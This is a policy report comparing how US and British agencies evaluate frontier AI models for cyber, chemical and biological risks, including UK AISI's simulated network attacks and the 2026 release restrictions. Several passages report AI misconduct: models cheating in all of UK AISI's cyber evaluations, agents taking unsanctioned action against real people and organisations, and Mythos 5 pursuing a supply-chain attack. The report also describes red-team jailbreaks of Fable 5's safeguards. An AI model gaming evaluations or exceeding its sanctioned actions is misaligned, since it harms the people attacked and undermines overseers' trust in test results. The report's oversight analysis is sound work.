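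Sehwag said that her team wanted to study how much a model helps a novice, but no novices take the DualChem test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a test of dangerous abilities should identify the attacker, the means the attacker already has, the obstacle that the model removes, and the resulting change in speed, scale or required expertise. DualChem's accuracy figures, about 50% in general and 67% at best, measure a model's knowledge, so someone else has to work out what they mean for an attacker.

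Scale withholds the questions, so outsiders can't check the answer key for mistakes, and the published accuracy figures are Scale's own. ChemBench is a public alternative that any chemist can check. It has 2,786 questions and answers from undergraduate and graduate chemistry, according to Inspect Evals' *ChemBench*.

Scale also has a commercial interest in testing. It builds testing tools for companies and governments, and its head of policy, Max Fenkell, said it could repeat the work in any other field the government cared about. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. There is no sign that this affected DualChem, but a university without such a shareholder would be an obvious choice to check a sample of the questions.

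### What academics add, and what keeps them out

Independent researchers are often the first to notice that a test has stopped being useful. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research institute RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory and found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer give evaluators much information. The Commerce centre used the same family of methods to measure DeepSeek's lag.

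Under the centre's formula, a model whose capability exceeds a task's difficulty by four units has a 98% chance of solving it, and a model that exceeds it by five has a 99% chance, so the task barely separates them. On a task four units harder, their chances are 50% and 73%. Ellison and colleagues found that some tasks still separate models well, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real threats. An agency that looked only at average scores could miss those gains, because the average includes many easy tasks on which scores can barely rise.

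Universities also supply specialists to write and mark questions, and their staff can criticise an agency in public without risking a government job. Several obstacles limit how far they can take part:

- **Clearances.** The government normally clears only US citizens. Many university AI groups depend on foreign students and staff, so a professor with a clearance may be unable to discuss the work with most of the group.
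- **Publication.** Export rules exempt research whose results the researchers are free to publish. The Academies' committee noted that this covers most or all basic research in biology. If a university lets an agency block publication, it can lose the exemption and may need a licence before some foreign students can join the project.
- **Access to models.** Unlike the Commerce centre, most academics have only the public version of a model, with all its safeguards, so they can't easily tell whether it lacks an ability or is refusing to show it.
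- **Money.** Few grant programmes will pay for an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 people, and publishing the result costs more.

MIT avoids some of these problems by doing classified research at Lincoln Laboratory instead of on campus. This keeps the campus open, but students and most professors are left out of the classified work. Universities that want to use the Energy Department's new AI platform may face a similar divide, because the White House's Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, requires the department to run the platform under classification, supply-chain and cybersecurity rules.

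Grants avoid most of the secrecy, but they became less certain in 2026. The National Science Foundation makes about 8,300 awards a year from more than 43,000 proposals, according to *FAS Comment RE* (2026) by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group. The federation found that the foundation's draft rules disallowed publication costs in one place and permitted them in others. The federation's *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?* explains that a wider rule proposed that year would have made such costs ineligible without prior approval. An academic who tests models on a grant might then be free to publish but unable to pay the journal's fee.

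### Can peers check a classified benchmark?

The NSA's cyber benchmark is secret, so it cannot go through ordinary peer review. Reviewers would need to read the tasks, try them on a model and publish their criticism, and nobody without access can do any of this.

Peers with security clearances can review secret work, and the government has long relied on such reviews. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore check each other's work on nuclear warheads. JASON, a group made up mostly of university scientists with clearances, has advised the government on secret subjects since 1960. Such reviewers can find a wrong answer key or an unrealistic task. But the agency usually chooses them and decides what to release, so the public still has to trust that it took their criticism into account.

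Some checks don't require seeing the questions. The NSA could publish how many tasks the benchmark has, how much a model's score changes when testers run it again, and how many tasks every recent model solves. Statisticians could use these figures to judge whether the threshold separates models reliably or often by chance. The agency could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test, a short code that changes if anyone edits a question. A cleared auditor could later use the code to confirm that two companies had faced the same test.

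In March 2026 the Commerce centre began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Such methods might let a university run its own questions on a company's model without seeing the model's weights or showing the company the questions.

Outsiders can use these checks to confirm that a classified benchmark gives consistent scores, but not that its tasks resemble real attacks. A consistent benchmark can still measure the wrong thing, and only someone who knows both the tasks and the targets can find that out. The public therefore has to rely on cleared reviewers to judge whether the benchmark is relevant.

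### FFRDCs as outside assessors

In October 2026, Mingyan Liu proposed that the Defense Department appoint such reviewers permanently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) sets out the plan, under which qualified federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) would assess the tests used to determine which models Executive Order 14409 covers. Like Hickok, Liu objects to the NSA both setting the standard and applying it.

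Liu named four candidates:

- the National Security Engineering Center, run by the non-profit MITRE
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute

All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have cleared staff and secure buildings. Limits on their outside work also keep them from depending on AI developers' money. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. Liu compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud computing services, in which outside assessors examine a product before officials authorise it.

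The four candidates are more independent of the companies than of the government. Defense sponsors all of them, and the NSA sponsors the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A centre that depends on the NSA for its work might hesitate to report that the agency's benchmark is poor. Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute would be a better choice, though their sponsor is still the NSA's parent department. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a separate proposal from the federation, would set up a laboratory at Commerce, which could give the government another source of expertise outside Defense.

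Liu acknowledges that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and facilities. The added time matters more than Liu allows, because the government has a model for at most 30 days before trusted partners receive it. If an FFRDC needed ten days to repeat the NSA's tests and could start only after the agency finished, the agency would have at most 20 days for its own work.

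Most of that delay is avoidable. An FFRDC could check the benchmark's tasks, scoring and threshold before any company submits a model. It could then repeat a small sample of the tests alongside the NSA, and repeat them all only when a model scores close to the threshold. A company whose model scores far from the threshold would lose little or no time.

Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does, so that a hospital network or a software maker could see whether it qualifies for early access. Publishing them would require no secret information and would not lengthen model testing.

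### A reserve of outside experts

In NSPM-11, his June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, Trump ordered a different way of bringing in outsiders. He gave the director of the Office of Personnel Management 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts" to set up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. The director had to coordinate with Homeland Security and consult Defense, Energy and the intelligence agencies, among others. According to the White House, members would come from outside the government and help with AI problems "as needed".

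*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the reserve's members as private-sector talent. The memorandum uses the word "non-governmental", which also covers university staff. It doesn't explain how the government will create the reserve, as the firm noted in the version of its alert on Mondaq. It also sets no date by which the reserve must exist, so the director could meet the deadline just by starting work on it.

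A reserve would be most useful if the government cleared its members in advance. When a new model shows an unexpected skill in virology, an agency with 30 days to examine it can't wait months for a virologist's clearance. With cleared members, it could have a virologist at work within days, without paying a full-time specialist in every field.

Conflicts of interest would be harder to manage. Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that make them, and an OpenAI engineer shouldn't judge an unreleased Anthropic model. Academics have fewer ties to these companies, although many receive research money or computing time from them. The government would also have to decide whether reservists can publish criticism of tests they have worked on. If they can't, a professor who gains access to a benchmark by joining may not be free to tell outsiders that it is flawed.

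## How Britain divides the same work

In Britain, one civilian body tests frontier models for most of the risks that the United States splits between departments. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Defence scientists, the intelligence agencies and the Home Office (the interior ministry) contribute expertise.

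### One institute and its partners

The institute opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, almost four months before Lutnick renamed its American counterpart. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, so the new name was partly a matter of presentation.

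Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the arrangement in a letter to Parliament. He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. He also warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. That June, Lutnick left autonomy out of the American centre's tasks. Britain already had a body responsible for this problem when agents began entering outside systems in 2026.

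| Risk | Who tests the models | Main partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | UK AISI | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) |
| Chemical and biological weapons | UK AISI | Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse material and other crime | UK AISI's criminal misuse team | Home Office |
| Loss of control | UK AISI | None named |
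| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Nobody named in the 2025 documents | None named |

The NCSC belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency and closest equivalent to the NSA. UK AISI measures what models can do for a hacker, and the NCSC advises businesses on how to protect themselves. The NCSC has no published role like that of the NSA's director, who decides which models count as dangerous.

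The NCSC and DSIT also share a centre that is trying out frontier models to defend the government's own networks. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) gives the limits of testing models in artificial environments as one reason for the trials.

Dstl helps UK AISI judge models' scientific abilities, but UK AISI runs chemistry and biology tests itself. On its written questions, human experts scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. UK AISI reports that models have since far surpassed the experts in biology and are catching up in chemistry. It says knowledge alone doesn't make a model as useful in a laboratory as a PhD-level researcher, so it also tests whether models can write procedures and work out why an experiment failed.

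In October 2026, UK AISI published a study of leaving dangerous material out of a biological model's training data, a safeguard that Evo's developers had used. UK AISI found that this worked on open-weight protein models but that further training might undo it. This supports the worry that Inglesby and Hanke had raised about Evo in August.

Neither Kyle's letter nor the February announcement mentions nuclear risk. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's warheads for the Ministry of Defence, has the necessary physicists and could be testing models in secret. Britain may also rely on NNSA, because a treaty has let Britain and the United States exchange nuclear weapons information since 1958. Either arrangement could work well, but a developer whose model gave a worrying answer about nuclear weapons couldn't learn from either document whom to contact.

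### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

A separate body, the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), does some of the research on protecting AI systems. Pat McFadden, a cabinet minister, announced it at a NATO conference on 25 November 2024. It started with £8.2 million from the Integrated Security Fund, a government budget for national security projects, according to LASR (2024).

The Laboratory for AI Security Research's government partners include the Foreign Office, DSIT, GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl and UK AISI, according to Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*. Its partners outside government are the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, the Alan Turing Institute and Plexal, an innovation company. Ministers also encouraged industry to invest.

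LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* describes the partners' tasks, which are mostly about making AI systems harder to attack. Oxford draws on five departments to study subjects including risks in AI supply chains. Belfast works with companies on security products that use AI, and Plexal recruits businesses. The laboratory might ask whether someone could tamper with a model before a power company installs it, while UK AISI would ask whether the model could help someone attack the company.

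Much of LASR's visible output so far is support for small firms. Plexal's *LASR Validate begins* describes a six-week programme in which industry tried out the small firms' AI security products. Cisco, the American network equipment maker, became the laboratory's first technology partner. It and the government sponsored a later group of firms working on supply chains, according to Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups*.

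It is harder to judge from outside what research the £8.2 million has paid for, and some of the work may be secret. The laboratory is meant to explore vulnerabilities in AI tools and the wider cyber ecosystem, according to TechRadar's *UK Government reveals all on its new bid to boost AI Security*. One small obstacle is that in May 2026 LASR's home page still had dummy Latin text in place of descriptions of its doctoral openings.

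### The Alan Turing Institute and defence

The Alan Turing Institute, a publicly funded charity founded in 2015, is Britain's national institute for AI and data science. Its defence and security research centre started in 2019 with £3.5 million, according to the University of Southampton's *The Alan Turing Institute launches new defence and national security applied research* (2019).

In 2025 the government wanted the institute to do much more defence work. Staff alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw its funding otherwise, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). On 15 August the institute's leaders agreed to do more on defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", meaning technology that Britain controls itself. Jean Innes, the chief executive, announced her departure three weeks later. By late October the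 institute had a new research programme, after what Claridge (2025), in *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*, called "a raft of resignations". It had also chosen Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore, to review how it could support the government.

Critics object to the work the Alan Turing Institute might give up. According to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, the institute's leaders allegedly told staff that ministers had no interest in its work on digital society and policy, and gave mixed messages about whether health and environment research could continue with outside money. A spokesperson said the institute would continue health and environment work that supported the government's priorities.

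If a minister can threaten an institute's budget over its choice of subject, its researchers may hesitate to publish unwelcome findings about the government's own use of AI.

But the government had some grounds for demanding change. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, found scientific excellence at the Turing but judged its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. It also recommended reinstating external scientific advice and scrutiny, which would help protect the institute's independence. The Turing had until September 2026 to prepare a plan.

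This turn to defence may not contribute much to the testing of frontier models. The Alan Turing Institute has worked with UK AISI and Anthropic on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. But in a 2026 job advertisement, the institute described its new defence programme as using AI to protect infrastructure, including old equipment, from cyberattacks.

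### A simulated attack in 32 steps

UK AISI's best-known public test is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. A model starts with access to one part of the network and tries to take over the whole, which requires 32 steps. UK AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt ends when the model has used 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes.

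UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview. In July, the institute and the American centre together tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

| Model | Attempts completed | Average steps reached |
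| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | Not given in the text |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given in the text |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | None reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 17 |

By July, four publicly available closed models had completed the network, and the best did so in seven of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

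A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. The later version completed the attack three times in ten.

Both simulations are easier to attack than a well-run network. Nobody defends them, and a model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. "The Last Ones" was also designed with a route to the end. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

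### What outsiders can check

UK AISI published the number of attempts, so readers can estimate how much luck might matter. Three completions in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The rise from three completions to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45% chance of finishing each attempt, one would complete at least three more attempts than the other about a quarter of the time. The later version's success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely.

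A model with a low score may still succeed if an attacker keeps trying. If Kimi K3 completes one attempt in ten on average, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success. In the simulation, the only cost of a failed attempt is computing, which can be cheap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that a full attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a real network, several conspicuous failures would probably alert someone.

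Publication also lets outsiders compare the two governments' findings. The American centre had put V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier across five fields. UK AISI found it comparable on short hacking tasks to a model released five months earlier, but on the 32-step attack it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that hadn't led the field. The two governments' findings may both be correct, because the size of the gap depends on the task. A policy that relies on a single estimate of how many months of warning there will be is therefore risky.

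In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking task models could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then solved nearly all of its longest tasks, even with a tight limit on tokens. Only six of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, so the test can no longer measure the best models precisely. The NSA's benchmark could have the same defect, but outsiders wouldn't know because it is secret.

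In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A published success rate alone doesn't reveal this cheating.

### Five points of comparison

| | Britain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests | One institute, with help from other bodies | Commerce's centre, the NSA for cyber and NNSA for nuclear risk |
| Budget of the Commerce centre or its British equivalent | £66 million in 2025–26, then £60 million a year | $10 million a year |
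| Publication | Frequent, with scores for named models | Few reports from Commerce since mid-2026, and a secret cyber benchmark |
| Legal power to demand a model before release | None used, as testing is voluntary | None used, as testing is voluntary |
| Universities | Grants, LASR and the Turing | Consortium, national laboratories, FFRDCs and grants |

Because UK AISI has both cyber and biological test results, it can consider a model as a whole. Biden's memorandum did not require any agency to do that.

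But it also concentrates the danger of testing. By late September 2026, UK AISI had disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later published an investigation into why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued a supply-chain attack, an attack on victims through software they rely on. The institute has since changed its security and says more work remains.

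The Associated Press put the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. DSIT (2025) plans £240 million for the institute over the four years to March 2030. That is £60 million a year, or about eight times the American centre's $10 million at $1.33 to the pound. The ratio leaves out spending by the NSA, NNSA and American national laboratories, and by the NCSC and Dstl, so it doesn't compare the two countries' total spending. The institute's budget falls by 9% after 2025–26, before inflation, and DSIT describes it as enough to maintain current operations. The institute will have to fund harder simulations with active defenders from the same budget.

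UK AISI also publishes voluntarily. It measured the gap between open and closed models during 2025 but kept the results internal until July 2026. Outsiders can't tell what else it has withheld. It is also part of a government department, whose ministers might someday prefer not to publish, as the White House reportedly did.

Universities take part in the British system mostly by receiving funding. UK AISI's Challenge Fund has £5 million for grants of up to £200,000, according to the UK government. Another programme, the Alignment Project, had £27 million from several funders and announced its first 60 projects in February 2026. Dstl, a government laboratory, has the role closest to that of FFRDCs in America.

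### Dependence on American companies

UK AISI has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its owner is American. So Britain's access to the most capable models depends on decisions that American companies can reverse.

UK AISI needs the most cooperation from developers for the models that have scored highest on its tests. Anthropic didn't sell Mythos Preview to the public, so UK AISI couldn't have bought access as an ordinary customer. For the comparison with Kimi K3, the testers also ran closed American models with their safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers can't do. UK AISI doesn't need anyone's permission to download an open-weight Chinese model.

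American export controls could also stop a company from giving British testers a model, even if the company wanted to. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put such controls on two Anthropic models for more than two weeks. A 2024 agreement with the American institute provides for sharing access to models, but that institute's successor has no permanent director and little money.

DSIT has its own reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. On the day Kyle renamed UK AISI, he announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and said the government wanted similar deals with other developers. Like the American Energy Department, DSIT has a conflict between testing companies' models and working with them. There is some evidence that this conflict hasn't silenced UK AISI, which published its investigation of Mythos 5 and reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra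 carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

If a company stopped cooperating, UK AISI could still test its model after a public release, but with the safeguards on and at the same time as everyone else.

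## Security testing and the pace of civilian release

A government that tests a model before release can find a dangerous ability while the developer can still hold back the model. But during testing, ordinary customers and a bank's security staff have to use an older model, and a rival may launch first. If a finding leads the developer to tighten its safeguards, these will usually also block some harmless requests after the launch.

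Releasing an untested model can also do harm, mostly to people other than its developer. If the model helps criminals shut down a hospital's computers, the developer keeps the revenue from an early launch while the hospital and its patients bear the damage. Testing before release has support on the American right. In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, urged him to test and approve powerful models before their release, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). In a poll of Republican voters that month, 79% favoured government testing before release and 87% favoured letting the government block a model that threatens national security. The Future of Life Institute, which published the poll, campaigns on the dangers of AI, so it is not a neutral source.

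The administration treats delay as a security risk in itself. In NSPM-11, the White House complained that "undue bureaucracy" had slowed the military's adoption of AI while America's competitors kept building. It told agencies to give their national security staff the most advanced models "without delay", and to close the gap between what those staff can use and what the public can buy. This is a good argument for getting models to soldiers and analysts quickly, but a weaker one for quick public release, since agencies can use a model before the public can.

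### The order Trump didn't sign in May

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the cyber testing order on 21 May 2026, but he postponed the signing when technology executives were already travelling to the ceremony. According to Kahn, developers could have given national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release under the draft. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported "at least" 90 days, which would be a minimum instead of a maximum. Kahn's account is more likely to be right, because Axios also reported it and the order Trump eventually signed sets a maximum too.

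David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg spoke to Trump in the last hours before the planned signing of the order, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks had reportedly said earlier that week that he wouldn't oppose voluntary testing. He then told Trump that the testing would work as a licensing system in practice and slow releases, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

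OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated they supported the draft, while Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies also build advanced models, lobbied against it. Musk's xAI had agreed to voluntary tests at the Commerce Department only two weeks earlier, so he may have objected more to the long review than to testing itself.

Officials disagreed too. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, rebuked Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, on social media after he compared the plan to the way the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. An industry source also asked Axios why the Treasury should lead the work on software flaws, and whether a company that gave its model to the US government for 90 days could still let allied governments test it. The second question mattered to Britain because UK AISI also relies on access to models before release.

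In the order he signed on 2 June, Trump cut the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days to 30, ruled out a compulsory licence and kept the Treasury's role. The public's wait may not shorten by as much, because trusted partners get the model after the government and their period of access has no time limit. If the government used its full 30 days and the partners then had the model for 60, the public would still wait 90 days after the government received it.

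Sacks was right that voluntary testing could turn into something like licensing, but the White House was already moving toward that without an order. By the time Trump postponed the signing, it had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos Preview, according to press reports that Kahn cites. Dropping the order therefore left companies with informal restrictions and no written limit on how long a review could take.

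### What a 30-day review costs

How much 30 days matters depends on how quickly competitors catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, found that the leading model on its index kept the lead for a median of about seven weeks (49 days). It also found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by about four months (122 days).

Suppose a developer has finished a model and all its own checks, and the government then takes the full 30 days. If competitors release their models on schedule, the developer's lead shrinks from 49 days to 19, a loss of 61%. Customers can use the new model for 92 days before open-weight models match it, about a quarter less than the 122 days they would otherwise have had.

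The government could also start its review while the developer is still checking the model. If the developer has D days of checks left at that point and the review takes G days, the review adds G − D days to the wait, or none if D is at least G.

| When the government's 30 days begin | Added delay | What remains of a 49-day lead | Days before open-weight models catch up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
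| After the developer's checks | 30 days | 19 days | 92 |
| 14 days before those checks end | 16 days | 33 days | 106 |
| 30 days or more before they end | None | 49 days | 122 |
| After the checks, with another 30 days for trusted partners | 60 days | None | 62 |

The table assumes that competitors skip the review. If every leading American developer went through it, each would launch about a month late, and the order in which they launched would hardly change. Customers would still wait longer, and a Chinese developer would gain about a month on all of them.

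Leads vary widely around the median, and half are shorter than seven weeks. A company with a three-week lead would lose all of it in a 30-day review. Other gaps are much longer. The Commerce centre put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier, and 30 days is only about 12% of that. Delay might also slow competitors if they train their models on the leading model's answers, because they can't do so until it is released.

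Some tests can start early. Government testers often want a model with reduced safeguards, so they can measure its capabilities before the developer has finished the filters. They have to test the filters later, because the developer may change them in the last week. An agency might spend the first 20 days on capabilities and the last ten on safeguards, then repeat a few capability tests if the developer has trained the model further.

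This only works if testers are available when a company submits its model. If a single team can test only one model at a time and two companies submit models on the same day, the second could wait 60 days. The Commerce centre's small budget makes such a queue more likely, and an outside assessor who repeated the NSA's tests would also need time. Adding testers might therefore speed up release more than shortening the legal maximum would.

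### Releases that security findings changed

Security concerns changed several releases in 2026, but the government's part varied a great deal.

| Model | What happened | The US government's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations | None in the original decision, but the White House later blocked wider access |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic withdrew it three days after release and restored it on 1 July | Commerce imposed binding export controls |
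| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI began with a limited preview and released it widely 13 days later | White House offices asked for the limit, and Commerce tested the model |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI released it in stages and restricted its cyber abilities | Not publicly established |

Fable 5 is the clearest case of the government stopping a commercial model. Anthropic released it on 9 June together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable's safeguards before release. The company claimed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

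UK AISI was making progress towards one. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, wrote on launch day that his team needed only a few hours to get the model to answer single malicious questions. After two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several malicious steps, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

A different finding led to the suspension. Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. On the evening of Friday 12 June, the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

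Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. If so, the researchers had found a weakness in the safeguards, but it gave attackers no new capability, because they could have used an older model. Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, and outsiders can't compare its evidence with the government's because the government's letter didn't explain its concern in detail.

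Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, the Commerce centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Commerce allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

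Anthropic accepted that the government could have the power to stop a release, but it wanted Congress to establish that power in law, with a transparent and fair process. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to turn into an attack and to find. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. A common scale would have given the company and Commerce specific scores to argue about, although a government that relied on developers' own scores would be trusting the companies it was supposed to check.

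In a milder case, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

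The preview began on 26 June. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's own testers planned two more weeks of work before the full launch. The company released the model widely on 9 July. The government's restriction may therefore have added little or no delay to the full launch, as in the parallel case in the table. However, OpenAI may have planned those two weeks because it already knew it couldn't release the model widely.

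Cybersecurity Dive quoted OpenAI's objection that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The Commerce centre did the extra testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the result as a "green light", but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". That is correct under Trump's order, but OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after Commerce had forced a competitor's models off the market, so it had good reason to think that refusing could harm the company.

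OpenAI described the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra as its own. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" cyber level of its safety framework. The rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. UK AISI tested Astra before its release, but it isn't publicly known whether the NSA did, or whether an American agency asked for any of the restrictions.

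Astra's release shows a way to reduce the conflict between speed and security. Most customers don't need a model that can break into networks, so a developer can block that ability and release the rest. But this works only as long as the model keeps refusing to help with such attacks, and Fable's safeguards came under attack within hours of its release.

### What defenders gain, and what buyers don't learn

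Early access gives defenders time to repair software before attackers have the same model. Suppose a company that makes hospital software receives a model 30 days before its public release. The company finds a serious flaw and has a patch ready after 20 days, and a hospital takes another 30 days to install it. The hospital is exposed for 20 days after the public release. If the company had received the model on the release date, the hospital would have been exposed for 50 days.

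The hospital gains 30 days without seeing the model. But it could gain as much by installing the patch sooner, though a small hospital may have nobody free to install it. The same problem would arise with the AI tools that CISA is supposed to help small hospitals obtain, because someone has to run them, check their findings and take machines out of service for repair.

Choosing who gets early access also affects competition. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that the trusted partner stage may create a tiered system, in which some companies get the best models first. If a large bank is a partner and a small one isn't, the large bank can repair its systems sooner. Unless the access terms limit partners to security work, the large bank might also learn to use the model in its business before its competitors.

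Organisations outside the scheme learn little from the government's tests. A community bank deciding whether to let an AI agent handle customers' email needs to know how often a stranger's message can hijack the agent. The NSA's benchmark instead measures how well a model can attack networks, and its results are classified. The Commerce centre's DeepSeek evaluation could have helped the bank because it measured hijacking and named the models, but the centre has published few such reports since mid-2026.

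Other decisions depend more directly on the secret results. If the NSA finds that a model is unusually good at attacking a certain kind of hospital equipment, a hospital would want to disconnect that equipment or repair it first. Publishing the attack would help criminals, but the government could still warn that a certain class of equipment needs urgent attention. It could also publish which version of the model it tested, and whether the safeguards were on, without revealing the test tasks.

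The clearinghouse for software flaws could pass on some of this information, but the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that someone suing a member might subpoena the member's records of known flaws. A bank's report of a flaw it had not yet fixed could then be used against it in court. The firm notes that a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information may offer some protection.

### Agencies that test models and also buy them

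The NSA assesses models that it and the rest of the Defense Department also want to use, which could bias its findings. Officials who want a model quickly may play down a finding that would delay it, and officials in a contract dispute may have a reason to overstate one. The scheme is voluntary, but a developer that stays out may be at a disadvantage for federal contracts, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*.

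NSPM-11 gives agencies more power over their suppliers. Agencies must drop companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against its policies, such as its rule that vendors must not be able to disable a military system. The law firm Crowell & Moring advised companies selling AI to the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies to watch closely how officials turn these policies into contract terms. If an agency makes an exception for testing or another purpose, its head must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell the public.

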